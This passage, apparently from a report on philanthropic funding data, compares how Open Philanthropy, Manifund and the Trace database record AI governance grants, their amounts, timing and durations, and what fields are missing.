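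No funder or tracker seems to publish both a range for governance's share of each grant and a separate field for the grant's length. The closest precedent for using ranges is Open Philanthropy's 2020 list of governance grants, which gave one for its OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy's ordinary grant list gives each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but the length often appears only in the description, where it is harder to use in calculations.

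Manifund's *Where regrantors give* describes one part of the organization's giving in unusual detail. It covers 331 grants worth $5.1 million, with the reasoning for each and totals by quarter. But Manifund's 2025 grantmaking cycle runs until the second quarter of 2026, so a $200,000 grant to Forethought from February 2026 counts toward 2025. The report shows when regrantors gave the money, but not how long each grant lasts.

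The Transformative AI Fund's planned quarterly reports would solve the problem of private grants, though only for a small fund.

Manifund's *Trace* is the tracker most likely to adopt a fuller standard. It combines funders' lists, tax filings and recipients' own disclosures. Its creators built it because they found no similar database comprehensive enough, and *Announcing Trace* lists five such databases. But someone would first need to check its AI-assigned cause tags.

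Trace is also growing too quickly to show trends reliably. It covered $2.8 billion when it launched in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by November, partly because it was still adding old records. Its code and data are open, so anyone could add fields for mixed work and grant length, but filling them in accurately would require information from the funders.
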